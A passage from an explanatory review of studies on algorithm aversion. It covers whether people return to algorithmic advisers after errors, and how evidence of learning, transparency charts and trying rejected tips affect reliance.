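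Both results are very uncertain. The estimated difference immediately after the bad advice was 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.27. Since the average weight on advice was only 0.36, the study could have missed a substantial aversion to the algorithm. The later difference of 0.32 has a 95% range of roughly 0.01 to 0.62, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. It was not significant at the 5% level without the adjustment for expectations. Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed an immediate difference.

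Everyone got the bad advice, so even with a larger sample we couldn't tell whether people were recovering from it or would have come to rely more on the algorithm anyway. A comparison group whose adviser was good from the start would help separate these explanations. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over many earlier periods, which gave them a reason to treat the first forecast as a fluke. Outside the study, people often have no such record when a program makes a mistake.

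The article doesn't report how accurate the final forecasts were, but relying more on good advice should have improved them. Leffrang and colleagues warn that growing reliance could also become blind, but their design can't test for this because the advice never became bad again.

### Signs that an algorithm learns

People may refuse to return to an algorithm because they think it will keep making the same mistake. In the earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants tended to think humans were better than algorithms at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If this belief is what stops people from returning, evidence that an algorithm learns should make them more willing to use it again.

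Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. A difference appeared once people had become familiar with an adviser that erred, but showing that the adviser could learn offset the effect of this familiarity. (Familiarity here means experience with one adviser, unlike the general familiarity with algorithms that went with less rejection in Rock–Paper–Scissors.)

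This supports the explanation, but an improving record is also a good reason to expect better advice next time. Suppose one program's errors over five rounds are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and another's are 6 every time. Both average 6, but anyone who believes the first program's improvement is real should prefer it for the sixth round. That preference doesn't require any special views about algorithms.

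Someone who has stopped using a program may not see it improve, so she may have to trust an announcement that it has. That is risky, because a program can improve a lot and still do the task worse than she does.

### Showing how it works

Another common suggestion is that people reject algorithms because they can't see how the algorithms work. Bohlen and colleagues tested this in their bike-rental experiment by showing some participants charts of how the model used each factor, such as temperature or time of day. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the charts chose it, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The average error was 109 bikes with the charts and 116 without, and neither difference was significant.

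The charts may have had a small effect that the experiment missed. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect on accuracy of the size they observed. But if secrecy were the main reason for rejection, the charts should have had a larger effect, since the right to adjust forecasts raised use of the algorithm by 23 percentage points in the same experiment.

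The participants were new users who saw the charts before making any predictions. Someone who stopped using a program because of a particular mistake may want to know what caused it, and she couldn't learn that from a general description of the model.

### People who ignored a tip and then tried it

People who change their minds without any intervention can also suggest what might help. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which people ran a virtual kitchen. After the kitchen lost its chef, players had four rounds to complete the same orders with two workers in as few steps as possible. An algorithm that had analysed earlier games advised 247 of the players to have the server cook twice. The advice was good but seemed wrong because the server was a slow cook.

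Only 24% to 48% of the players who received the algorithm's tip followed it, depending on the round, whereas 83% to 88% of another group followed a more intuitive tip from earlier players. Yet 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip found the best possible solution in the last round, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else.

Some players rejected the tip and later came back to it. One ignored it for two rounds and needed 38 steps each time. After this trouble, the player tried the tip and finished both remaining rounds in 34 steps, the minimum. Another player tried the tip at once, needed 41 steps and never used it again.

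The first player resembles the insulin patients who turned to the algorithm after their own mistakes. The second shows that a single trial can mislead, because the tip worked only if players reorganised the rest of the kitchen around it, and a first attempt could easily go worse than the old routine.

In a follow-up with 60 new players, those who said that following the tip had led to bad results were less likely to say they would follow it in later rounds (correlation −0.46 in the third of the four rounds). But 47% of the players who had thought the tip was probably flawed and had not intended to follow it said that it drew their attention to new ideas. People can therefore keep rejected advice in mind as something to try when their own plan fails.

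The comments and correlations can't establish what made players return, but they suggest an experiment. Researchers could wait until people had rejected an algorithm several times, then have a random half of them follow it for a few rounds in which errors cost them no money. If those people went back to it more often than the others once money was at stake again, the risk of losing money by trying it had probably helped keep them away.
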